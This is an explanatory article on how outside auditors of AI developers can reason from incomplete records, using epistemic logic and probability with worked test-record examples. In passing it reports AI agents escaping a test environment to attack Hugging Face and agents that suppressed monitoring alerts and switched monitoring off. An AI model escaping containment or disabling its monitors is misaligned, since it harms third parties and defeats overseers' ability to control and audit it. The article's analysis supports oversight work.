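# How external auditors infer developer behaviour from partial observation

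## What an outside auditor wants to know and what it can see

An external audit of an AI developer, the organisation that builds an AI system, is a check by people who do not work for it. The auditor examines the developer's records, systems and staff, then gives an opinion on whether it keeps its own safety promises and obeys the law. Accountants have long audited company books, but auditing AI developers is a new practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as independent verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its practices against outside standards. The paper argues that both require deep access to non-public information. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that nobody was yet doing such audits in this full sense.

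Governments have begun to ask for outside audits. A law that the governor of Illinois signed in July 2026 requires the largest developers, from 2028, to hire independent third parties every year to audit their compliance, according to the law firm Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the reports. The accord is voluntary and, as the National Law Review noted in *Trump's AI Accord*, does not specify what an auditor must test. The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

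Even an auditor working in the developer's offices sees only part of what happens there. It has to infer the rest from the records it receives, the traces it finds and the gaps it notices.

### The company's conduct and the model's behaviour

An outside auditor may want to know about a model's behaviour or its developer's conduct. Questions about behaviour include whether the model can write working attack code and whether it lies to users when a lie would help it finish a task. An auditor with access can answer these by running the model, and can run it again if the first answer looks odd. Questions about conduct include whether the company ran the safety test it had promised, whether it reported an incident in time, and whether its engineers used the new model for a month before anyone reviewed it. The auditor can't rerun these past events and has to infer what happened from whatever evidence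 remains.

A company can skip every promised test and still release a model that behaves well, perhaps because the tests would have found nothing, or run every test and release a model that does damage, because tests miss things. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging a whole company by one part of it an "abstraction error". In their examples, an auditor examines the flagship product but not an internal tool with broader permissions. Or it tests a system in one configuration, and the developer then loosens a filter or connects a new tool. Or it finds the public interface well defended but never checks how the company stores the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could run without any of the public safeguards. Each finding is true of what the auditor examined but misleading about the company. They also found that most outside assessments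 still concentrate on what models can do.

A model's behaviour is evidence of its developer's conduct, and sometimes it is the first evidence anyone gets. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and misled the public about how closely it supervised such tests. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that every major AI lab has identified the same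 problem and that OpenAI has made an extensive and open effort to address it. An auditor cannot tell from the attack alone who is right, because a lab with decent procedures might still have one such escape and a negligent lab might go a year without any. But the auditor can usefully ask how much more probable the escape was if OpenAI was negligent than if it was careful.

To judge a developer's conduct, an auditor also needs a standard to compare it with. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, provides one for the largest developers. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) (AGORA is an archive of AI laws and policies), a large developer must write, publish and comply with its own safety framework, so breaking a commitment in that framework is a breach of law. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments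 when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house. A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Apart from deaths, injuries and losses above a billion dollars, the statute counts an event as a critical incident only if a model deceives its own developer to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another firm's servers and hurts nobody may well fall outside the reporting duty. The 15 days to report start when the developer notices the incident. So a company with no incident reports may be hiding something, may have had nothing reportable, or may not have been looking.

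### How observation falls short

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies, holding much of the technical expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check. The evidence therefore starts out with the company being audited. Some of it is missing by the time it reaches an auditor, and the reasons can be quite different.

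One reason auditors see only part of what a large developer does is that nobody can read all of its logs. In the more thorough kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues hope to see next, the auditor works from samples of logs and repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations to check whether they went as described. The auditor can calculate its chance of missing a rare lapse if it draws its sample at random, but not if the developer picks the sample.

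California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as those same concerns allow, and must keep the original for five years. An auditor who finds a redaction therefore knows that something was removed and that, during those five years, someone could in principle produce it. Other documents are never published, even in redacted form. California exempts incident reports and developers' summaries of the risks from their internal use of models from its public records law, so an auditor without official standing cannot simply request them.

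The developer's own choice of what to show is harder to handle. Brundage and colleagues warn that outsiders who rely on public information can rarely tell whether a company "softened or withheld" its bad results, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments even when they grant access. In its complaint against OpenAI, California says its subpoenas produced publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications describing "select" incidents. It says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, which the state says the company put at more than 80 losses of control in testing. If that is accurate, the state knows roughly how much it is missing, which most auditors do not. Developers can also choose when to disclose. Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*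 that AI companies have often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

Then there are records that nobody ever made. OpenAI's position, according to the complaint, is that it learned it had lost control of the agents attacking Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. In October 2026, the Associated Press reported, the company disclosed that agents in use inside its own systems had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. For any stretch in which a monitor was off, the log an auditor would want may simply not exist, and neither a subpoena nor an honest employee can produce it. Deep access does not cure this. OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with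 four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with staff among the things they may receive. That is generous by past standards, and it still covers only what the company recorded or its people remember. (Which kinds of access help with which questions is a matter of its own.)

### Three probabilities and one rule

An auditor with a gap in its evidence can be unsure about three separate things. *Dynamic Update with Probabilities* (van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi, 2008) distinguishes them in its logic of how beliefs change when people learn something new, including when they see only part of an event.

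The prior probability of a claim, such as that this developer cuts corners, is how likely the auditor thinks it is before seeing the new evidence.

The occurrence probability is how likely an event is to happen if a given state of affairs holds. Van Benthem and colleagues illustrate it with the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door and shows that there is nothing behind it. What the contestant should conclude depends on how likely the host was to open that door for each place the car could be. Likewise, an auditor who receives a document from a developer needs some idea of how the developer comes to hand over documents.

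The observation probability is the weight an observer gives to each event it may be witnessing when it cannot see clearly which one it is. For example, an onlooker watches a colleague read a letter from a funding agency but cannot see whether it is an acceptance or a rejection. The colleague, who knows, looks smug, so the onlooker gives more weight to acceptance. That weight describes what the onlooker thinks is happening now, which is different from how often the agency funds people.

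When the auditor can see plainly what happened, it needs only the prior and occurrence probabilities, and Bayes' rule combines them. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which set the chance that something is true against the chance that it is false: a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, writing P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true,

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

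The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The new odds are the old odds times this ratio.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that engineers used a new model before its review. The auditor then finds that computer use jumped in the week before the review. It estimates that early use would produce such a jump 60% of the time and ordinary work 15% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4. The new odds are 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. The probability has tripled, but early use is still less likely than not because the starting probability was low. If the auditor had received only a reassuring summary that the company would have written whether or not engineers had used the model early, the likelihood ratio would have been 1 and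 the odds would not have changed.

If the auditor is not sure what it saw, it also has to account for the observation probability, and a formula called the product update combines all three.

### The release-test example

In this example, a developer has promised to run a full safety test before every internal deployment, meaning before its staff start using a new model in their work. Outsiders see little of this internal use. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so a developer doesn't have to publish a report when it releases a model only to its own staff. The state receives only a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

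Suppose the auditor considers two kinds of developer: a careful one that runs the promised test 95% of the time, and a lax one that runs it 60% of the time. The auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that this developer is lax, which is odds of 1 to 4. The figures are illustrative, and real companies come in more than two kinds, but the overlap between the two is realistic. Because the careful developer skips 5% of its tests and the lax one runs more than half of them, no single test, run or skipped, can prove which kind the auditor is dealing with.

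The auditor also sees only records of the tests, not the tests themselves, so it has to keep the three probabilities separate. Suppose it asks for the test record of one deployment and doesn't receive it. The developer may have skipped the test, run it without keeping a record, or withheld the record. The 95% and the 60% are occurrence probabilities that bear only on whether the test took place. Poor filing has its own occurrence probability, which may be much the same in careful and lax companies, and the chance of withholding probably depends on what the record would show. An observation probability is how far the auditor leans towards one of these explanations given what it saw, such as an empty folder with the right date on it or a lawyer's letter about trade secrets. An auditor that combines all of these into one figure for "record missing" may conclude that the developer skipped a test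 it ran, or blame bad filing when the test was skipped. It can also count its own suspicion twice, if it reads the empty folder as a skipped test because it already thinks the developer is lax, and then multiplies by the 20% as well.

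## Listing the possibilities and who can tell them apart

The auditor with the missing test record had three explanations for it: a skipped test, bad filing or a withheld record. Before judging how likely each one is, the auditor needs to list them all and note who can tell which ones apart. The developer, unlike the auditor, usually knows whether it is withholding something. Dynamic epistemic logic, the logic of how knowledge changes, is a way to keep such lists and revise them as things happen. In its basic form it has no probabilities, so a situation is either possible or impossible.

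### States, knowledge and public announcements

An epistemic model (unrelated to AI models) consists of a set S of states, any of which might be the real situation; a relation ~ᵢ for each party i that links the states i cannot tell apart; and a table V of which basic facts hold in which states. As van Benthem and colleagues define it, a party knows a claim in state s if the claim is true in every state the party cannot tell apart from s, including s itself.

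Suppose a developer has run a safety test, but nobody has opened the results file. There are two possible states, "passed" and "failed". Neither the developer nor the auditor can tell them apart, so neither knows the result.

Logicians usually assume that every state links to itself, that links run both ways, and that they chain together. Because every state links to itself, the real state is always among those a party considers possible, so whatever the party knows is true. The party also knows every logical consequence of what it knows. The logic therefore gives the most an auditor could work out from its evidence. A real auditor with ten thousand pages of logs to read can't draw every consequence and may work out much less.

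The simplest change is a public announcement, in which everyone hears a claim, accepts it, and deletes the states in which it is false. If the developer and the auditor open the file together and read "passed", they both delete the "failed" state. Both now know the result, each knows that the other knows, and so on, which logicians call common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) notes that this treatment assumes announcements are true and completely trustworthy. An auditor can't assume that of a developer's press release. If the developer claims in a release that the system passed, the auditor can delete only the states in which the developer didn't make that claim.

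Some true statements become false when announced. If a whistleblower tells the auditor "the system failed and you don't know it", the second half stops being true as the auditor hears it. The statement "the auditor has not seen the incident log" in an audit report can also become false, so it is safer to date it.

### A result that only the developer reads

Little of what happens inside a company is public in this sense. *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (Baltag, Moss and Solecki, 1999) covers more private events. People can be unsure about what is happening just as they can be unsure about how things are, so the paper represents events the same way it represents states. An event model lists the events that may be happening, the events that each party cannot tell apart, and a precondition for each event, which is a claim that must be true for the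 event to happen.

Say the developer's safety lead now opens the file. The auditor is in the room and sees the lead reading but can't see the screen. The event model has two events. "Reads pass" can happen only if the system passed, and "reads fail" only if it failed. The developer can tell these events apart and the auditor can't.

The product update combines the two models. It pairs every state with every event and keeps the pairs in which the state meets the event's precondition:

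S′ = {(s, e) : pre(e) is true in s}

A party cannot tell one pair from another if it could tell apart neither the states nor the events:

(s₁, e₁) ~′ᵢ (s₂, e₂) if and only if s₁ ~ᵢ s₂ and e₁ ~ᵢ e₂

The basic facts stay as they were, since reading a result doesn't alter it. Here is the product for the unopened file:

| State and event | Possible? | Pairs the developer considers | Pairs the auditor considers |
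|---|---|---|---|
| passed, reads pass | yes | this one | both possible pairs |
| passed, reads fail | no | – | – |
| failed, reads pass | no | – | – |
| failed, reads fail | yes | this one | both possible pairs |

Suppose the system passed. The developer considers only the first pair possible, so it knows the result. The auditor considers both the first and last pairs possible. The system passed in the first and failed in the last, so the auditor doesn't know the result. But the developer knows the result in both pairs, so the auditor knows that the developer knows it.

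Higher-order knowledge is knowledge about what someone else knows, and it can matter in an audit. If the file had been an incident log, an auditor who saw the lead read it would know, without reading it, that California's 15-day reporting period had begun by that day for any reportable incident in the log. The developer knows that the auditor doesn't know what is in the file, and can decide what to tell the auditor on that basis.

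If the auditor only suspects that someone has opened the file, the event model needs a third event, "nobody reads it", which has no precondition and which the auditor can't tell from the other two. The product now has four possible pairs, since "nobody reads it" can happen whether the system passed or failed. In two of them the developer doesn't know the result either, so the auditor no longer knows that the developer knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* works through a similar case, in which Bob leaves his playing card face down on a table and can't tell when he returns whether Ann has looked at it. It also points out that the event model covers only what people can tell about the event, so the same model works whatever they knew beforehand. If the auditor had already learned from a leak that the system failed, the model with the two reading events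 would still be correct, and the auditor would still know the result in the product.

The reader's reaction may also reveal something about the result. If the auditor were certain that the lead would smile only at a pass, a smile would remove "reads fail" from the list and the auditor would know the result. If the auditor only thinks a smile is more likely after a pass, both events stay on the list, as they did for the onlooker with the smug colleague.

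### Events the auditor never notices

Now suppose the lead opens the file at midnight, finds that the system failed, and tells nobody. The auditor believes the file is still unopened. The event model has two events, "the lead reads that the system failed" and "nothing happens". When the lead reads the file, the auditor considers only "nothing happens" possible.

In the product, the real situation is the pair (failed, reads fail). The auditor considers two other pairs possible, (passed, nothing happens) and (failed, nothing happens). In both, the developer hasn't seen the result, so the auditor is wrongly sure that the developer doesn't know it.

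The relation "cannot tell apart" cannot represent an auditor who wrongly believes that nothing happened. Every situation links to itself, so the real situation is always on the auditor's list, and anything true across the whole list is true in reality. This auditor can lack knowledge without ever holding a false belief. To describe a mistaken auditor, the links have to become one-way. They lead from the real situation only to situations in which nothing happened, and none lead back. The links then represent what the auditor considers possible, and "knows" has to weaken to "believes".

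The problem gets worse if the developer later says, truthfully, that it has known the result since that midnight. The auditor deletes every situation in which this is false, which leaves none. With an empty list, every claim is true in all the situations the auditor considers, so by the definition it now believes everything, contradictions included. Baltag and colleagues found the same breakdown in a story about three children who have to work out whether their own foreheads are dirty. One child falls asleep while the other two tell each other what they see, and when those two later announce that they know the answer, she has no possible situation left. Baltag and colleagues grant that a real child would suspect some kind of cheating, but their logic doesn't model that. Later logics rank situations by plausibility instead of deleting them, so that a party can fall back on one it had thought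 unlikely.

An easier protection is to include the event in the list of possibilities from the start. In another version of the story, the third child only pretends to sleep and thinks she hears whispering. The later announcement confirms her suspicion, and she correctly works out that her own face is clean. This time the two whisperers have false beliefs, because they think she slept through it. A developer would be in their position if it didn't realise that its auditor had seen the server's access log.

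The same risk applies to the missing test record. Suppose an auditor considers only two explanations, that the developer skipped the test or that it filed the record badly. If the auditor then finds the filing flawless, it will be certain that the developer skipped the test. If the developer actually ran the test and withheld the record, the auditor cannot discover this by reasoning from its list, however carefully, because the list omits that possibility.

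Deliberate deception has its own event model. In the audit version, the lead reads that the system failed but arranges for the auditor to overhear, as if by accident, that it passed. The auditor then has three false beliefs: that the system passed, that the developer knows it passed, and that the developer thinks the auditor overheard nothing.

Listing the possibilities is hard even in toy cases. Baltag and colleagues needed five events to model a scene in which the third child wakes and openly suspects the other two, and they say their formulation was the last of several. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) calls designing such models for several parties who see different things "far from a trivial matter".

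### Matching a log to what each developer would do

So far each event has had a fixed precondition. An auditor more often has a log, and what an entry means depends on the rules the developer follows. *Hidden Protocols* (van Ditmarsch, Ghosh and colleagues, 2013) proposes public observation logic for such cases. Each state carries the sequences of observations that a party would expect if that state were real. When something happens, everyone deletes the states where no expected sequence begins with what has been observed so far. In the remaining states, they keep only the parts of the expected sequences that could still follow.

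One of their examples is about greeting people with kisses on the cheek. People in the Netherlands often give three, while most other Europeans give two. After two kisses, an observer can't tell whether Simon has a Dutch connection, because a three-kiss greeting starts the same way. A third kiss would show that he does.

Let t stand for a test and d for a deployment. A star means "repeat any number of times, including none", and a plus sign means "or". A careful developer, who tests before every deployment, produces logs of the form (td)\*. A lax one, who sometimes deploys without testing, produces (td+d)\*. If the log reads t, d, t, d, the developer could be either careful or lax. If the next entry is another d, the auditor knows that the developer is lax, because (td)\* allows only a t after a complete pair.

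No log can prove that a developer always tests before deploying, because every sequence that fits (td)\* also fits (td+d)\*. After a hundred tested deployments in a row, the auditor still can't rule out the lax state. Those deployments count as evidence against it once the auditor has probabilities. The logic also can't distinguish the careful and lax developers of the release-test example, because both sometimes skip a test and so both have the expression (td+d)\*.

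If the auditor sees only deployments, it sees each sequence with the t's struck out. Then (td)\* becomes d\*, and (td+d)\* becomes (d+d)\*, which is also d\*. Both states therefore remain possible, however many deployments the auditor sees. Striking out letters by hand works for a single auditor, but the logic assumes that everyone sees every action, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues left to future work the case of actions that only some parties can observe.

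A missing test also counts against a developer only once the developer deploys without it, because until then the test may still be coming. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which a guard interrogates prisoners one at a time, and the prisoners can signal to each other only by switching a light. The guard knows that they are following one of two schemes. Under one, a prisoner who has counted enough changes of the light must announce that everyone has been interrogated. If a prisoner who has reached that count leaves the room without announcing this, the guard can rule that scheme out.

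An observer's expectations depend on what it knows about errors. *On Simple Expectations and Observations of Intelligent Agents* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two children watch a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot is heading either for its power source, down and to the left, or for the place where it empties its dust, up and to the right. It moves left. Bob concludes that it is going to recharge. Alice knows that it sometimes makes a wrong move on the way to empty its dust, so she keeps both possibilities. Bob happens to be right, but only because he hadn't heard about the fault. An auditor who learns that the developer's logging system sometimes loses test entries is in Alice's position. A careful developer's logs may then also look like (td+d)\*, so a d without a t before it no longer proves that the developer skipped a test.

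### What the computation costs

A computer can do this reasoning, but the amount of computation depends heavily on the question. The question may be whether a claim is true in a model that someone has already written down (model checking) or whether any model would make the claim true (satisfiability).

Model checking with only public announcements is in the class P, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Event models make it much harder. Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013) proved in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that model checking with them is PSPACE-complete. Such problems need only a modest amount of memory, but the best known methods can take exponential time. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2018) notes that the problem remains PSPACE-complete even with two parties and ordinary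 two-way links, so an audit with one developer and one auditor is no easier in the worst case.

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Verifying Expectations and Observations of Intelligent Agents* that model checking for public observation logic is also PSPACE-complete, but they found easier questions within it. Checking what an observer can conclude from one given log is in P. Deciding whether some log of limited length would reveal a fact is NP-complete, like many scheduling puzzles that software handles well in practice. Their program took about 10 milliseconds to answer one small question about what an observer learns from a farming drone's movements. The full PSPACE difficulty arises with questions about logs of any length, or questions that nest "every log" inside "some log".

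In *Reasoning About Knowledge on Regular Expressions is 2EXPTIME-complete*, Ghosh, Ghosh and Schwarzentruber (2025) proved that the satisfiability problem of public observation logic can take doubly exponential time. If a problem of size n took 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, size 5 would take about 4 billion and size 6 about 18 billion billion. A regulator might face this problem if it wrote a long list of demands about who should be able to learn what from a company's logs and wanted a computer to check that all of them could hold at once. An auditor who is only reading a log doesn't face it. Ghosh and colleagues also note that, with event models, no algorithm can decide in general, even for two parties, whether some sequence of actions would bring about a chosen state of knowledge.

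In a large audit, checking the actual log takes little computation as long as the list of states stays small. If the auditor treats each of 30 deployments as separately tested or untested, it has 2³⁰ states, more than a billion, even before considering who knows what. Public observation logic avoids this problem when a developer follows a regular pattern, since (td)\* covers any number of deployments in a few symbols. Otherwise the auditor has to group deployments that it has no reason to treat differently, and it loses any detail that would have distinguished them.

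## Computing a new belief from prior, occurrence and observation

An auditor who only lists possibilities still knows, after seeing a hundred tested deployments in a row, only that the developer may be careful or lax. To use this evidence, the auditor has to assign probabilities to the possibilities. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Meets Probability* (van Benthem, 2009) gives the ability to compress past experience as one reason for adding probability to logic. Logicians introduced the different kinds of probability one at a time.

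### Adding probabilities to announcements and events

Kooi (2003), in *Knowledge, Chance, and Change*, gave each party a prior probability for every state and calculated how a public announcement changes those probabilities. States in which the announcement is false are ruled out, and the probabilities of the rest are scaled up in proportion. An auditor who gives 50%, 30% and 20% to three explanations, and then learns that the third is wrong, ends up with 62.5% and 37.5% for the other two.

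Kooi's logic does not represent how a speaker chooses among true statements, and an example that Kooi took from Casper Albers shows why this matters. Someone throws a fair die, looks at it, and tells you that the number is even, that it is odd, or that it is a multiple of three. You hear "even" and want to know the probability of a six. If the speaker says "even" whenever that is true, the probability is 1/3. If the speaker tosses a coin after a six to choose between "even" and "multiple of three", the probability is 1/5, because a six then leads to "even" only half as often as a two or a four does.

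Van Benthem's *Conditional Probability and Update Logic* (2003) gives each event an occurrence probability in each state. The weight of a state paired with an event is the state's prior probability times the event's occurrence probability in that state. For the coin-tossing speaker, the weights of two, four and six are 1/6, 1/6 and 1/12, so six has a fifth of the total. In this version, everyone sees exactly which event happens. Van Benthem remarked that his probabilities did not cover an observer who knows that something has happened but not what.

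He also found that Bayes' rule can fail when people learn things about each other's knowledge. Suppose there are three equally likely states, X, Y and Z, and the system passed its test in X and failed in Y and Z. The auditor can't tell X from Y, and the developer can't tell X from Z. "The auditor doesn't know the result" is true in X and Y, while "The developer knows the result" is true only in Y. If someone announces the first statement, Z is ruled out, so the developer knows the result in both remaining states and the probability of the second statement rises from 1/3 to 1. If someone announces the second statement instead, only Y remains, so the auditor knows the result and the first statement has a probability of 0. Bayes' rule would therefore give the second statement a probability of 0 × (1/3) / (2/3) = 0 after the first is announced, but the correct probability is 1. An auditor can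 take in documents about plain facts in any order, but has to keep track of when each statement about who knew what was made.

### The three-part rule

Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi then added the observation probability, in a paper that went through drafts in 2006 and 2008 before its publication in 2009. Their probabilistic event model has five parts, shown here with the release-test example:

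- a finite set E of events: "test run" and "test skipped";
- for each party, a relation linking the events it can't tell apart: the auditor can't tell these two apart and the developer can;
- a set Φ of conditions, no two of which can hold together: "the developer is careful" and "the developer is lax";
- a function pre, which gives the probability of each event under each condition: 95% and 5% for a careful developer, 60% and 40% for a lax one;
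- for each party and each event that may really be happening, the weights which that party then gives to all the events.

The preconditions of the earlier event models, which an event either met or didn't, have become numbers in the fourth part. The fifth part holds the observation probabilities. A party that sees clearly gives all its weight to the event that is really happening. The conditions must exclude each other so that each event has a single occurrence probability in each state. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic update in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* takes an average where conditions overlap.)

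The update keeps every pair of a state s and an event e that has an occurrence probability above zero. For a single auditor, the weight of a pair is

new weight of (s, e) = P(s) × pre(s, e) × P(e)

and dividing each weight by the total of all the weights turns them into probabilities. The full formula also records whose beliefs these are and what is really going on:

P′ᵢ((s, e), (s′, e′)) = Pᵢ(s)(s′) × pre(s′, e′) × Pᵢ(e)(e′) / (the sum of the same product over all states and events)

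Here (s, e) is the real situation, and the formula gives the probability that party i then assigns to (s′, e′). The same model can therefore represent the beliefs of both an auditor who sees a record unclearly and a developer who knows what is in it.

The total can be zero if the auditor had ruled out everything that could have led to what it saw. In that case, van Benthem and colleagues set all the new probabilities to zero, which leaves the auditor with no usable beliefs. *Probabilistic Epistemic Updates on Algebras* (2016), which restates the update in two steps, requires every state and every event to have a probability above zero so that the update is well defined.

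### A gland that may be swollen

The main example in van Benthem and colleagues is a hypochondriac who reads about a disease that affects 1 person in 100,000. A certain gland is swollen in 97% of people with the disease and in nobody without it. He feels the gland, but he has never examined it before and can't decide. He puts the chance that it is swollen at 50%. The rule gives three weights:

- ill, with a swollen gland: 0.00001 × 0.97 × 0.5
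- ill, with a normal gland: 0.00001 × 0.03 × 0.5
- healthy, with a normal gland: 0.99999 × 1 × 0.5

Dividing by the total, 0.5, gives probabilities of 0.0000097, 0.0000003 and 0.99999. The first two add up to 1 in 100,000, so he is exactly as likely to be ill as before.

The 0.5 appears in every weight and in the total, so it cancels. Each state is left with its prior probability times the sum of the occurrence probabilities in that state, which is 1 because some event must happen. So an observation that is equally likely under every event doesn't change the probability of any state, whatever the occurrence probabilities are.

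If a firmer touch had made him 90% sure that the gland was swollen, his estimated chance of being ill would have risen to about 1 in 11,400. He would have to be about 99.999% sure of the swelling to think he was more likely ill than not, because the disease is so rare and healthy people never have the symptom.

After the 50% observation, he thinks there is about 1 chance in 100,000 that the gland is swollen, because swollen glands are so rare. The 50% reflected only the evidence from his fingers, before he took that rarity into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes the observation probability as uncertainty, independent of the information the event conveys, about which event took place.

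In the 2006 draft, van Benthem and colleagues use an example in which the prior, occurrence and observation probabilities all make a difference. A parent thinks it equally likely that Mary did or didn't take a cookie. If she took it, there is a 30% chance she will admit it, and if she didn't, she will say no. She mumbles an answer that the parent thinks is 80% likely to be "yes". Multiplying the three probabilities gives weights of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.12 if she took it and said yes, 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.07 if she took it and said no, and 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.10 if she didn't take it and said no. The probability that she took the cookie is therefore 0.19/0.29, or about 66%. A clear "no" would have lowered it from 50% to only 41%, because Mary would usually say no even if she had taken it. An auditor has much the same problem when interviewing an employee with something to hide.

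### A redacted test record

In the release-test example, the auditor starts with a 20% belief that the developer is lax. The auditor asks for the test record of one deployment and receives it with most of the text blacked out. From the record's length and a few visible column headings, the auditor weighs "test run" against "test skipped" at 70 to 30.

| Developer and event | Prior | Occurrence | Observation | Weight | New probability |
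|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful, test run | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.532 | 81.6% |
| careful, test skipped | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.012 | 1.8% |
| lax, test run | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.084 | 12.9% |
| lax, test skipped | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.024 | 3.7% |

The weights add up to 0.652. The two "lax" rows make up 0.108 of that, so the belief that the developer is lax falls from 20% to 16.6%. The same calculation with other observation probabilities gives:

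| Weight on "run" and "skipped" | Belief that the developer is lax | Belief that the test was run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 (clear record of a test) | 13.6% | 100% |
| 70 / 30 | 16.6% | 94.5% |
| 50 / 50 | 20.0% | 88.0% |
| 30 / 70 | 26.4% | 75.9% |
| 0 / 100 (clear record of a skipped test) | 66.7% | 0% |

A clear record of a completed test lowers the auditor's probability that the developer is lax by 6 percentage points, while a clear record of a skipped test raises it by 47. Lax developers also run most of their tests, so a completed test is only weak evidence of care, but a lax developer is eight times as likely as a careful one to skip a test. The auditor should consider the developer more likely lax than not only when it gives "skipped" a weight of about 94% or more.

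The record favours "skipped" by 70 to 30, but the auditor still ends up about 76% sure that the test took place. Before seeing the record it was 88% sure, because both kinds of developer run most of their tests, and the record is too weak to outweigh that. This calculation is correct only if the 30/70 split describes the record alone. If the split is the auditor's final opinion, with all the evidence already taken into account, the auditor needs a different rule, called Jeffrey's rule.

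The distinction matters most when the auditor already suspects that the developer is lax. Suppose the record is so heavily redacted that it favours neither event, but the auditor's suspicion leads it to read the record as 30/70. Its belief rises from 20% to 26.4% without any evidence. If it does the same with three more equally uninformative records, its belief reaches 51.6%, and it will wrongly attribute the increase to the four documents.

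An auditor also cannot use a record to distinguish between explanations that predict it equally well. Van Benthem and colleagues note that states meeting the same condition keep their relative probabilities through an update. If the auditor divides "lax" developers into disorganised ones and ones who skip tests on purpose, and both run 60% of their tests, then no number of test records will change the relative probabilities of the two. The auditor would need another kind of evidence, such as an email.

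### Several records

To use another record, the auditor applies the rule again, starting from the new probabilities. Van Benthem and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that either is fair or can only land heads. Every head makes the trick coin more likely, and a single tail rules it out. From even odds, five heads in a row raise the probability of the trick coin to 97%. In the release-test example, no single result rules out a possibility the way a tail does.

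Each clear record of a test multiplies the odds of "lax" by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. Three such records bring the belief to 5.9%, and a fourth brings it to 3.8%. For a 70/30 record the multiplier is 0.54/0.68, or about 0.79, so it takes seven of them to bring the belief below 5%, to 4.7%. Two 70/30 records lower the odds here by almost exactly as much as one clear record. If a fifth clear record shows a skipped test after four clear records of tests, the belief jumps from 3.8% to 24%, higher than where it started.

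All of this assumes that the records are independent given the type of developer, so once the auditor knows whether the developer is careful or lax, one record gives no more information about the next. Van Benthem and colleagues say that their treatment assumes independent events and that an observer may change its mind about a speaker's reliability before they next meet. Records from one company often share a source, so the independence assumption can easily be wrong.

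Suppose one manager signs all the test records. Whatever kind of developer this is, the auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that the manager signs only when the test took place and a 20% chance that the manager signs everything. Van Benthem and colleagues represent this kind of doubt by making the hypothesis part of the event. In their example, a stranger may be a truth-teller or a liar, and the events are pairs such as "a truth-teller says A" and "a liar says A". Here the events are "an honest manager signs", which can happen only after a test, and "a manager who signs everything signs", which can always happen. The auditor gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 respectively.

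One signed record lowers the belief that the developer is lax from 20% to 15.0%, and eight lower it to 6.8%, its lowest point. Further signed records raise it again, and after a hundred without a gap it is back at 19.6%. Even a careful developer skips about five tests in a hundred, so an honest manager would have left a few records unsigned. By then the auditor is 98% sure that this manager signs everything, which makes the signatures almost worthless as evidence about the developer. Eight signed records from eight different managers, each with a separate 20% chance of signing everything, would have lowered the belief to 1.6%.

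### Working out the result beforehand

Van Benthem and colleagues proved that any statement in their logic about what will hold after an event, such as "after reading the record, the auditor will give 'lax' a probability below 5%", is equivalent to a statement about the present. They write [A, e]φ for "φ holds after event e of event model A" and give equivalences, called reduction axioms, that remove the [A, e] step by step.

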